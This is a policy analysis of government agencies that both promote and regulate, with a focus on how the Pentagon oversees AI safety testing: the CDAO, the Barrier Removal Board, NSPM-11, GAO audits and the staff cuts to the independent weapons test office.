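Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the merger would remove the "firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a Politico Pro article republished by Representative Jared Huffman's office. The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought the new bureau could still focus on safety if the department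 designed it properly. Other members of Congress paid little attention. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that several senators appeared not to know about the plan in April.

Funding may matter more than how the agencies are organised. The administration proposed to cut the combined staff of the two bureaus by 20 percent, although Burgum told Congress he wanted "more inspectors" and would save on support staff. The order requires the new bureau's director to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement within nine months and to report on improvements to inspection within a year. According to the order, the department carries out more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year. A bureau with fewer staff could keep that number high by making each inspection shorter, and a regulator whose only job is safety would face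 the same temptation.

On August 3, 2026, the department proposed, through the merged bureau, to relax its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The merger was not to blame, because the policy came from above the leasing and safety bureaus. This was the Trump administration's second attempt to ease those safety requirements, according to Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, and the first came while leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus.

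### What 144 agencies show

Case studies can't show whether agencies with two tasks do worse in general, so Carrigan compared 144 federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured how well each programme had met its goals. Carrigan averaged them for each agency, giving more weight to larger programmes.

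| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The Bush administration's budget office scored agencies with mixed roles about 9 points lower than the rest. If there were no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for agencies' budgets and political leanings, or for the departments they belonged to. The political adjustment was worth making because the office gave noticeably higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation.

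However, the mixed agencies scored about as well on their regulatory programmes (49.0 on average) as on their other programmes (48.2), so they did not sacrifice regulation to their other work. Carrigan suggests that having several goals leaves staff less sure what they are working towards, and that separating the tasks within an agency makes them harder to coordinate.

The equal scores are weak evidence against the multitask model, which predicts that one task will suffer for the other, because the budget office could score only the results it could see. In the worked example, the office that skips testing would also have received a high score. An agency that met every published target but neglected a rare danger could have done well in Carrigan's data, and this is the kind of neglect that worries critics of military AI.

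The comparison also can't show that splitting an agency would raise its score. Only eleven agencies did nothing but regulate, and governments may combine tasks because the tasks are entangled, which would make them hard to do well under any arrangement. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, narrows the concern to cases where an agency's priorities conflict with its programmes' targets.

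Still, the average gap is a reason to be wary of mixed roles. Carrigan also concludes that combining tasks can sometimes be better than dividing them, depending on how closely the tasks are connected. The 2017 version of Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* warns of a cycle in which governments create agencies with several purposes, break them up and later create them again. In 2026, the Interior Department re-created an agency of this kind.

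### Other ways to protect a neglected task

Biber also thinks splitting agencies has limited use because many tasks are too closely connected. Biber writes that it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, since they would need another agency to settle their disputes.

Congress can instead take a decision away from an agency and make it itself. For decades the US Forest Service decided which forests to protect from logging. As timber became more valuable, the agency increasingly reopened areas it had closed. The Wilderness Act of 1964 gave Congress the sole power to create or abolish wilderness areas. This works for a few important decisions, but Congress has had to pass dozens of laws to manage the wilderness system, and it could not legislate every technical choice.

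Another approach is to change who works at the agency. The National Environmental Policy Act, which the Atomic Energy Commission had read so narrowly at Calvert Cliffs, did this indirectly by requiring environmental studies. To write them, agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists, who brought different professional loyalties. Biber cites evidence that this happened at the Forest Service and at the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The specialists still worked for the agency whose projects they assessed, but their careers were now in the task it had neglected.

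Finally, Congress can have a second agency watch the first, with the power either to comment on its decisions or to block them. Commenting takes few resources, but comments are easy to ignore, as the safety board for the nuclear weapons plants has found. The Endangered Species Act provides a power to block. It requires other agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects don't drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this. Biber expects that a power to block would protect a neglected task better than comments do, but would cause more delay and more lawsuits.

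## The Pentagon's AI office: speeding adoption and overseeing responsible use

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten specialist posts for Responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist. It placed them in its AI office, the CDAO, which also leads the adoption of AI. The Pentagon had combined Responsible AI work with AI adoption before the CDAO existed.

### How one office got both jobs

In 2018 the department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to move AI "into operational use", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The centre coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. Its own early work included projects on equipment maintenance, disaster relief and troops' health.

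In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff can find out how a system works and where its results come from, and "governable" means that they can switch it off if it goes wrong. The department asked the centre to coordinate putting the principles into practice, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The JAIC Rolls Out DoD's Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The centre was a natural choice because it employed people who understood the technology, but the assignment made it responsible for both spreading AI and restraining it.

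Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks restated the principles in a memo in May 2021 and added six broad "tenets" on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. From that month, a Responsible AI Working Council served as the permanent forum where the armed services and defence agencies could discuss the subject. The council then wrote the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022). This plan contains 64 "lines of effort", tasks such as developing testing tools and training staff, and assigns each one to a particular part of the department.

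Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO in December 2021. The new office replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, absorbed three other digital teams and reported directly to the deputy secretary. A February 2022 memo directed it both to lead AI policy and to "break down barriers to data and AI adoption". The 2022 plan put the CDAO in charge of all aspects of AI adoption and treated Responsible AI as part of that job.

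On August 14, 2025, Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO down a level. It now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". The debate that followed was mostly about adoption. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take the move as a sign that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, disagreed. In Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), he said the move had left the office "laser-focused on delivering capability to the warfighter".

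The move also matters for safety. If the CDAO overrules a safety specialist's objection to a schedule, the next official above it is now the one responsible for delivering new technology. Harold Price was in a similar position at the Atomic Energy Commission, where until 1961 he reported to the manager who ran its promotional programmes. But the move probably changed less than this comparison suggests. The CDAO was already responsible for both speeding AI adoption and overseeing responsible use. Feinberg, the deputy secretary who used to supervise it, also wanted speed, since he said he was moving the office to accelerate delivery.

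Congress could require by law that the head of the CDAO report directly to the Secretary, as it did for the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. This would shorten the reporting chain between the CDAO's safety specialists and the Secretary, but the specialists would still work for an office that promotes AI.

### The argument that safety brings speed

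The department has never described its two aims as conflicting, since it expects troops to adopt what they trust. The CDAO lists trust alongside speed and focus on its website, saying that "technology is useless without trust". Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), sees the Trump administration's policy similarly. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Horowitz, describes the policy as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements.

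This argument has considerable merit. A single office can also bring in safety specialists while engineers are still designing a system, when changes are inexpensive. An outside reviewer usually arrives later, when the only choices left may be to accept the system or to abandon it and waste the money already spent.

However, the department has made this argument part of the safety specialists' job. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. They said it was also supposed to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". So the unit that employs the safety specialists has a dual mandate, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff were asked only to regulate.

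The argument is hardest to apply when a safety step takes time. Suppose a team has tested a target-recognition model for a month and wants two more weeks to look for rare errors. If troops would notice those errors and abandon the model, waiting two weeks is the faster way to get it into lasting use. But if the errors would stay hidden for a year, perhaps because the model misreads a type of building that seldom appears, the troops will trust it either way. The office then doesn't need to wait to earn their trust, even though the errors could endanger people in those buildings, and only a rule or a reviewer would make it wait.

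### The 30-day target

In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the CDAO to make arrangements with its suppliers so that the latest AI models could be in use within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this would be "a primary procurement criterion".

The strategy also listed seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. One of them, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The 30-day target applies both to models that draft letters and to models that help choose what to strike.

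Hegseth wants to hurry because models improve quickly, and troops with an old one may be at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier releases a better model every 60 days and a full evaluation takes 45. Troops would then have the newest model for only 15 days out of every 60. Stopping the evaluation after 30 days would double that, but would expose troops to any faults the last 15 days of testing would have revealed. While they wait for a full evaluation, they still have the previous, tested model, so they lose only the improvement.

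The choice would be easier if suppliers let the department test models before releasing them and evaluators automated more of their tests. That takes staff and equipment, though, and the workload is growing. On May 1 the department increased the number of suppliers whose frontier models may run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match. If each of the eight suppliers released a model every 60 days, evaluators would receive a new one about once a week.

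Law professor Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an "extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building a system for testing AI throughout its life. She is right about the change of direction, but 30 days could be plenty for a small chatbot update. It seems much too short for a new model that will rank targets, unless the department has done most of the testing beforehand.

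Hegseth also told the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and to base future funding "principally" on those measures. Usage shows whether people trust a system, but not whether it is reliable. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to a model that writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. A persuasive but unreliable model could therefore score well and receive more money. The measure of mission impact could correct for this if it counted mistakes, but the public strategy does not require that.

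### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth named "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department had to eliminate, along with slow contracting, slow hiring and the security approvals software needs to run on a military network. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying such barriers were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

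The Barrier Removal Board is the strategy's main tool for this. It meets monthly, can waive any requirement not in statute, and refers other obstacles to senior officials. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was responsible for setting it up, also supervises the CDAO and receives its monthly reports on speed. Disputes over whether to keep a safety requirement therefore end up with someone who is also responsible for fast delivery.

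The board's power covers nearly everything the department calls Responsible AI, because the 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets and the 2022 plan are the department's own documents. Even without a waiver, these documents bind people only loosely. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of Responsible AI, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day."

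Some of the barriers were worth removing. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, call their removal "long overdue". For example, Hegseth wanted one organisation's security approval to count elsewhere in the department, which saves time without necessarily making anyone less safe. A body that can cancel pointless rules is useful, perhaps even to a safety regulator.

The strategy sets no conditions for a waiver. Tillipman pointed out that it does not mention compensating controls, the precautions that replace a waived requirement. If the board waived a field test, for instance, it could limit the system to training exercises or have a second analyst check the system's results for three months. It could also give each waiver an end date and report it to Congress. The strategy allows these measures but doesn't require them.

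### A new meaning for Responsible AI

Hegseth also changed what the department means by Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He required models to be free of "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and of suppliers' usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". The CDAO had 90 days to produce tests of a model's objectivity. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use".

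There is a reasonable case for the demand about usage policies. Elected officials, unlike software companies, answer to the public for what the armed forces do, and commanders need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. A test of objectivity might even improve safety if it caught models that make things up, although Hegseth was mainly concerned with ideology.

But a model could meet both demands and still perform poorly. The 2020 principles covered whether a system is reliable, whether people can trace its results and whether they can switch it off. Hegseth's section on Responsible AI mentions none of these. He did not repeal the principles, and GAO still treated them as the basis of Responsible AI in October 2026.

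His demand also makes the department's own limits more important. If the department refuses to accept suppliers' usage policies, the remaining limits are the law and the department's own rules, many of which the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

### Who is responsible for assurance?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation (adapting commercial AI to government needs), assurance and accountability. It also ordered penalties for contractors that repeatedly go against the new policy and a revision of the rules on autonomous weapons.

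The assurance part requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as it should under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working in conditions its designers did not expect. People can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable system to suit their objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one. These definitions are much closer to the 2020 principles than to Hegseth's version of Responsible AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped make policy on emerging technology, thinks NSPM-11 "shows more continuity than change".

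Trump gave the work on assurance to several offices:

- The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the director of the NSA had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk. It was due by October 3, and four White House officials would review it before publication.
- The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI by the same date. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review these.
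- The White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had to write a policy on how agencies govern their use of AI in such systems. They had until September 3.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that NSPM-11 does not say which office is responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are right about the money, since Trump told agencies to prioritize research on reliable and controllable AI only as far as their existing budgets allowed.

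The complaint about responsibility is partly right. NSPM-11 specifies who writes the risk strategy and the testing methods, but not who must run the tests on a particular system, check that an agency has used the methods, or hold back a system that fails. Congress had already created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials in its defence act for 2026, and the committee's work includes policy on evaluating AI, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. Because several groups share responsibility for the rules and no one is clearly responsible for the result, each group could reasonably say that it did its part if a poorly tested model caused a disaster.

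The NSA, which was chosen for testing methods, belongs to the Defense Department, so the choice does not put testing in a separate institution. But the agency has a lot of technical expertise and does not have to report its deployment speed to Emil Michael. NSPM-11 does not mention the CDAO. The joint risk strategy has to set "baseline AI security practices", and its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. That means preventing theft, tampering and breakdowns, which does not address targeting errors by a secure system, such as mistaking a school for a barracks.

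NSPM-11 places accountability in the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads must make sure nobody uses AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that its use respects Americans' privacy and civil liberties. These protections are important but do little for a foreign civilian near a target, who must rely on the assurance rules and the laws of war.

Horowitz supports making commanders accountable and notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out its own policy. Commanders can take responsibility for a strike, but they cannot test a language model, so good decisions depend on someone else having found out what the model gets wrong. Nguyen suggests that Congress put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and pay for independent evaluation, which would answer much of Kane and Chaudhry's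 complaint.

Trump did set conditions for one kind of waiver. An agency may keep a contract for no more than a year with a company that has repeatedly gone against his policy, and the agency head must report the exception to two White House officials within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could easily adopt similar rules for waiving a safety test.

### The October 2026 review

The best outside evidence on how Responsible AI works in practice comes from GAO. It began an audit in September 2024 at a Senate committee's request and published the results on October 14, 2026. It interviewed officials, read the CDAO's records and surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services and several intelligence and combat organisations. Each of the ten answered questions about one AI system or project, such as software for recognising targets.

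EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report the main answers:

| Answer about the chosen system or project | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring after deployment (the rest did not know) | 7 |
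| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

A careful team should find risks, so the six projects that had identified them are not necessarily the worrying ones. It would be more useful to know how hard the other four had looked. The four without matching requirements are a clearer problem, because engineers build and test a system against its requirements. Some of the projects were still early, though, so their teams may have had time to add requirements later.

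The ten systems cannot represent the whole department, as GAO stresses. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The survey also closed on August 14, 2025, the day Feinberg moved the CDAO and almost five months before Hegseth's strategy, so it can't show the effect of either change.

#### The council, the posts and the plan

The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems then that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan. The Air Force struggled to find out what others had done as it set up its own oversight. The council has started meeting again, but it still has no charter setting out its purpose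 or how often it should meet, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

Seven of the CDAO's ten Responsible AI posts were still vacant in February 2026, and officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill them while it reorganised after its move.

Work on the 2022 plan has also been slow. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the department had aimed to complete 56 percent of it by the end of the 2024 budget year, 76 percent by the end of 2025 and 84 percent by the end of 2026. By April 2026 it had completed 55 percent, just short of the 2024 target. To meet the 2026 target, it would have needed to finish 19 more lines in the next five months.

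GAO also found that the CDAO had no way to measure whether Responsible AI was working. It only counted finished tasks, and one of the first was choosing an official to lead on Responsible AI in each part of the department. That is a sensible start, but it doesn't by itself make any system more reliable. The office does count users of GenAI.mil. According to its website, a million people have entered nearly 40 million prompts.

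GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not acted on them by October 22, but that was only eight days after the review came out.

### Neglect or conflict of interest?

These failures have two possible explanations. The office may have neglected safety work because it was small, busy or badly organised, or it may have had a conflict of interest and left the work undone because doing it would have hindered adoption. More staff and better management can fix neglect, but a conflict of interest will remain as long as the same people are responsible for both jobs.

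Much of GAO's evidence points to neglect. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before Hegseth wrote his strategy. Officials blamed competing work, which included a toolkit for generative AI and another safety task, a government-wide effort to manage AI risks.

The office has also been slow with tasks that would help adoption. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timetable for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce, which any large AI programme needs to know, but that recommendation was still open in May 2026. The department also missed its July deadline for the initial demonstrations of the pace-setting projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. These delays suggest that the pursuit of speed alone doesn't explain any neglect of safety.

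The staffing decisions are better evidence of a conflict. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered every part of the department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI talent faster. A month later the CDAO did not expect to fill seven safety posts. A reorganisation can delay any recruitment, but seven posts is a small number for such a large department, and leaders who cared about them could probably have made an exception.

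The strategy itself is the strongest evidence. In it, the Secretary lists testing among the obstacles to remove and bases funding on usage, which gives officials a reason to skip a safety review even when they have time to do it. This does not prove that anyone has skipped a particular test, but it does show that the department's leaders want staff to choose speed when it conflicts with safety.

The two explanations can also be hard for an auditor to tell apart, because the incentives in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would produce the same vacant posts, missed meetings and unfinished plans as neglect. Most likely, ordinary neglect caused most of the problems up to 2025, and the January strategy has since made them harder to fix by rewarding the office for something else.

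GAO's recommendations mainly deal with neglect. If the department carried out both, the council would meet regularly and ten specialists would be at work, which would be a real improvement. But the specialists would still work for an official whose superiors judge the office by its speed, and the Barrier Removal Board could still waive the requirements they wrote. If the department fills the seven vacant posts quickly after the reorganisation, neglect was probably the main problem. If the posts stay vacant while the office hires for its other projects, it will be hard to blame the reorganisation for the vacancies.

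### The six tests

The CDAO writes most of the department's general guidance on AI, and the rest of the department is responsible for applying it under the 2022 plan. The CDAO's Policy Branch plans to revise or add to existing policy. It looks for gaps and risks by comparing real uses of AI with current policy in "sandboxes", which are joint exercises with other agencies. The exercises are a good way to find missing limits, but the branch has to write any new limit in line with Hegseth's strategy. The NSA's role in testing methods is the main exception to the CDAO's control.

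GAO's account of the Responsible AI Division mentions no power to stop a system. The organisation that buys a system can decide not to field it, and a commander can decide not to use it. The test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025, has some powers over large programmes. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has the most influence over AI requirements across the department, and Hegseth gave that official's board a special power to remove requirements, not to enforce them.

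The CDAO controls the division's staffing and has left most of its positions vacant. Elsewhere in the department, each organisation has to find its own people and money for its share of the 2022 plan. Officials in the survey told GAO that better access to people who understood the guidelines would help them use AI responsibly.

Hegseth chose the current CDAO, Cameron Stanley, a former Amazon Web Services executive. He announced the appointment in January together with the new strategy, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that Stanley would focus on accelerating development and overcoming roadblocks. A safety specialist in the division therefore works under Stanley, Michael, Feinberg and Hegseth, all of whom have committed to faster adoption. Even if none of them is hostile to safety, the specialist could still notice that they would prefer news that supports faster adoption.

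The CDAO could fare much better on access to data. Hegseth's strategy allows it to order the release of any of the department's data to people with clearance and a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a request must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The safety board for the nuclear weapons plants would welcome such a rule. Hegseth introduced it to help developers, but the wording would also cover a reviewer who wanted test results or records of errors. Access still has practical limits. The CDAO does not have a complete list of the department's AI systems. The Marine Corps told GAO the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

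The CDAO's monthly reports to the deputy secretary and the under secretary focus on speed. White House officials will see the new testing methods, but NSPM-11 allows those who write the methods to withhold them from the public. Congress has had to rely largely on GAO, whose audit took two years. By the time the audit was published, its survey answers were fourteen months old, and the department had a new AI strategy and had used AI to help plan a war.

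## The Pentagon's independent weapons tester

Unlike the safety specialists in the Pentagon's AI office, the department's weapons testers have special legal protection from the officials above them. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs a small office inside the department and is legally independent of everyone who develops or buys weapons. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut most of the office's civilian posts, which did not require changing that law.

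### The M16, the Sergeant York and the Bradley

Before 1983, the armed services largely evaluated the weapons they had developed. Troops in Vietnam received M16 rifles that had not been adequately tested and that malfunctioned in combat. The Army's Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, failed tests but stayed in development until the Defense Secretary cancelled it in 1985. Two Democrats in Congress cited both weapons in a letter to Hegseth and noted that the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

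Army officials allegedly misled Congress about how the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, performed, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In 1986 Congress made the new office responsible for overseeing live-fire tests, in which testers fire realistic munitions at a system to see how well it and its crew would survive.

Even an honest officer who has spent years working on a gun will tend to see a bad test result as a problem the next version will fix, and may be right often enough to keep believing it.

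### What the director can and cannot do

Two statutes set out most of the director's powers. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* and PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduce them with their amendments. For a major weapon programme, the process works like this:

1. The president appoints a civilian as director, without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice.
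2. The director can take a concern straight to the Secretary or deputy secretary without anyone's approval. The law makes the director independent of the under secretaries for acquisition and for research and engineering. The second of these supervises the AI office.
3. Before operational testing begins, the director must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding.
4. The services run the tests. The director can send observers and see any records the director considers necessary. The manufacturer's employees can take part only in work they would also do in combat.
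5. The director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary, which deals with the kind of complaint lawmakers had about the Bradley.
6. Until Congress has that report, the department cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches.
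7. Every January the director reports to the Secretary and Congress on the year's testing.

The director has no veto. The law requires the director to report on a weapon before full production, but the Secretary can order full production even if the report finds the weapon useless. The department can also send a weapon into combat before the report is finished, in which case the director must complete it "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

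The director also cannot run developmental testing, the trials that engineers use to find and fix faults during design. This keeps the director from judging his or her own work, but it can also delay the independent opinion until changes are expensive.

Congress has weakened the director's position before. Until 1993 the law required the director to report to the Secretary "personally". Congress removed that requirement, and a year later gave the director the right to communicate views directly to the Secretary. That right is useful, but it is weaker than reporting only to the Secretary.

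### The cuts of 2025

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Hegseth issued on May 27, cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with no more than one senior executive. It ended contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

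The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some early accounts put the cut at just over half instead of three-quarters. They relied on a defence official's count of 94 staff, including military personnel, reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

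The office issued six layoff notices between June and October, before a temporary funding law paused layoffs across the government. Civilian posts had recovered to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The recovery was uneven across programmes. By January 2026, cyber had nine of its former ten posts and land warfare had five of nineteen.

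#### The department's case

Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and delayed weapons. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He was partly right about duplication, because each service has its own operational testers, and the director's staff mostly review those testers' plans and results. In November 2025 Hegseth defended faster buying more generally: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow testing may also endanger troops by making them wait years for a weapon they need.

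GAO partly supported the department in December 2025, when it found that test policies did not consistently follow good modern practice. It wanted the department to involve testers earlier and test in repeated short rounds, with continual advice from users. But those reforms require more of testers' time during development. By August 2026, the department had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Congress.

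The services' testers still work for the services that want the weapons, which is why Congress added an independent office. Former senior defence officials made this objection in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, although they accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding. The promised saving is only about 0.02 percent of the department's proposed $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Speed is the better argument for the cuts, but the department had not given Congress an analysis to support them by May 2026.

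#### What Congress did about the money

The law already required the director to have "sufficient professional staff", but it did not specify how many people were sufficient or who should decide. Hegseth maintained that 30 civilians could carry out the office's core legal duties.

In December 2025 Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out those duties. It also allowed the director to hire help from federally funded research centres and told the Secretary to provide the funds. The department's next budget request cut the office's money by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Secretary can still claim to have met the new duty, because he makes the request and how much is enough is a matter of judgment.

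### What the auditors found

GAO audited the reorganisation in the first half of 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes or had to cover kinds of warfare they did not know well, including electronic warfare. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

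The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Even so, the number of programmes for each authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost four, counting the 45 posts the office had after the partial recovery.

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or finished testing, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a campaign group that monitors government, reports that the office dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle from its list. The choice is odd, since the M16, an earlier Army rifle, was part of the reason the office was created.

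GAO's audit is evidence that the office lost capacity, but not yet that weapons got worse. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. That isn't very reassuring, since the reorganisation was only a year old and fewer people were looking for faults.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

The office's procedures suit tanks and aircraft, which change slowly and are bought in batches. Testers can examine a design thoroughly before the department makes the expensive decision to build hundreds of vehicles or planes. An AI model has no comparable point for testing, because the department can give it to thousands of users at once and the supplier may replace it a few weeks later.

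A test result applies to the version tested. An update that improves a model overall can make it worse at something specific, such as recognising vehicles under snow, and the supplier may not know. Testers can rerun old tests on the new version, but these will mostly find faults that somebody has already thought of.

A language model can also be used for many tasks, and good results in summarising reports are weak evidence that it can rank targets. Performance also depends on the users, because a tired analyst may miss a mistake that a careful one would catch. Operational testing is meant to measure how the system and its users perform together.

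To be 95 percent confident that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single such mistake (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The same arithmetic limited what the Atomic Energy Commission could claim about reactors in 1965. Testing the model for ten different jobs would take about 30,000 trials, or 1,000 a day to finish within the department's 30-day target for deploying new models.

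Computers can do that when the right answers are known, as with a library of labelled images, but exercises with troops are much slower. Testers could save time by reusing some of the evidence from earlier versions, or by testing the riskiest jobs first and allowing the model to do only the jobs it has passed. Both approaches require experienced people to judge what an update has changed.

#### The new route for software

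In December 2025 Congress created an alternative route for testing that fits AI better in some ways. It covers new programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" and others the Secretary chooses. A service collects data throughout the system's life, including from real operations, instead of preparing for one large test. The government owns the raw test data, and the director can see all of it for any programme under the office's oversight. This is a big advantage because so much knowledge of a model otherwise stays with its supplier.

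In exchange, these programmes no longer need the initial operational test that the law requires of major weapons. The director cannot require a particular test plan or approve one in advance. The director can still report weaknesses in the annual report, but the service can keep testing and updating in the meantime.

Continuous evaluation is probably the right method for software that changes every month, but it requires constant work from analysts who understand the data. Congress introduced it seven months after Hegseth cut the office's staff. The old system at least made the department wait for one report, whereas under the new one an overstretched office could fall behind without delaying anything.

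### Which AI systems fall under the office

The director must monitor all operational testing in the department, but the director's strongest powers apply to "major" programmes, meaning those above certain cost thresholds and any others the director designates. How closely the office examines an AI system therefore depends more on how the department buys it than on what harm it could do.

| How the department buys the AI | What the law requires | What the director can do |
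|---|---|---|
| As part of an older major weapon programme | An operational test and the director's report before full production, unless the Secretary moves it to the new route | Approve the test plan and report to Congress |
| As a new software programme | A test strategy and continuous data collection, but no initial operational test | Evaluate the data if the programme is on the oversight list |
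| Through the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding | No explicit requirement for the director's oversight | Oversee the programmes on the office's list |
| As a commercial model below the cost thresholds | No automatic review by the director | Designate it as a major programme |

In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier acquisition efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO has not shown that the services do this, but it asked Congress to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these efforts.

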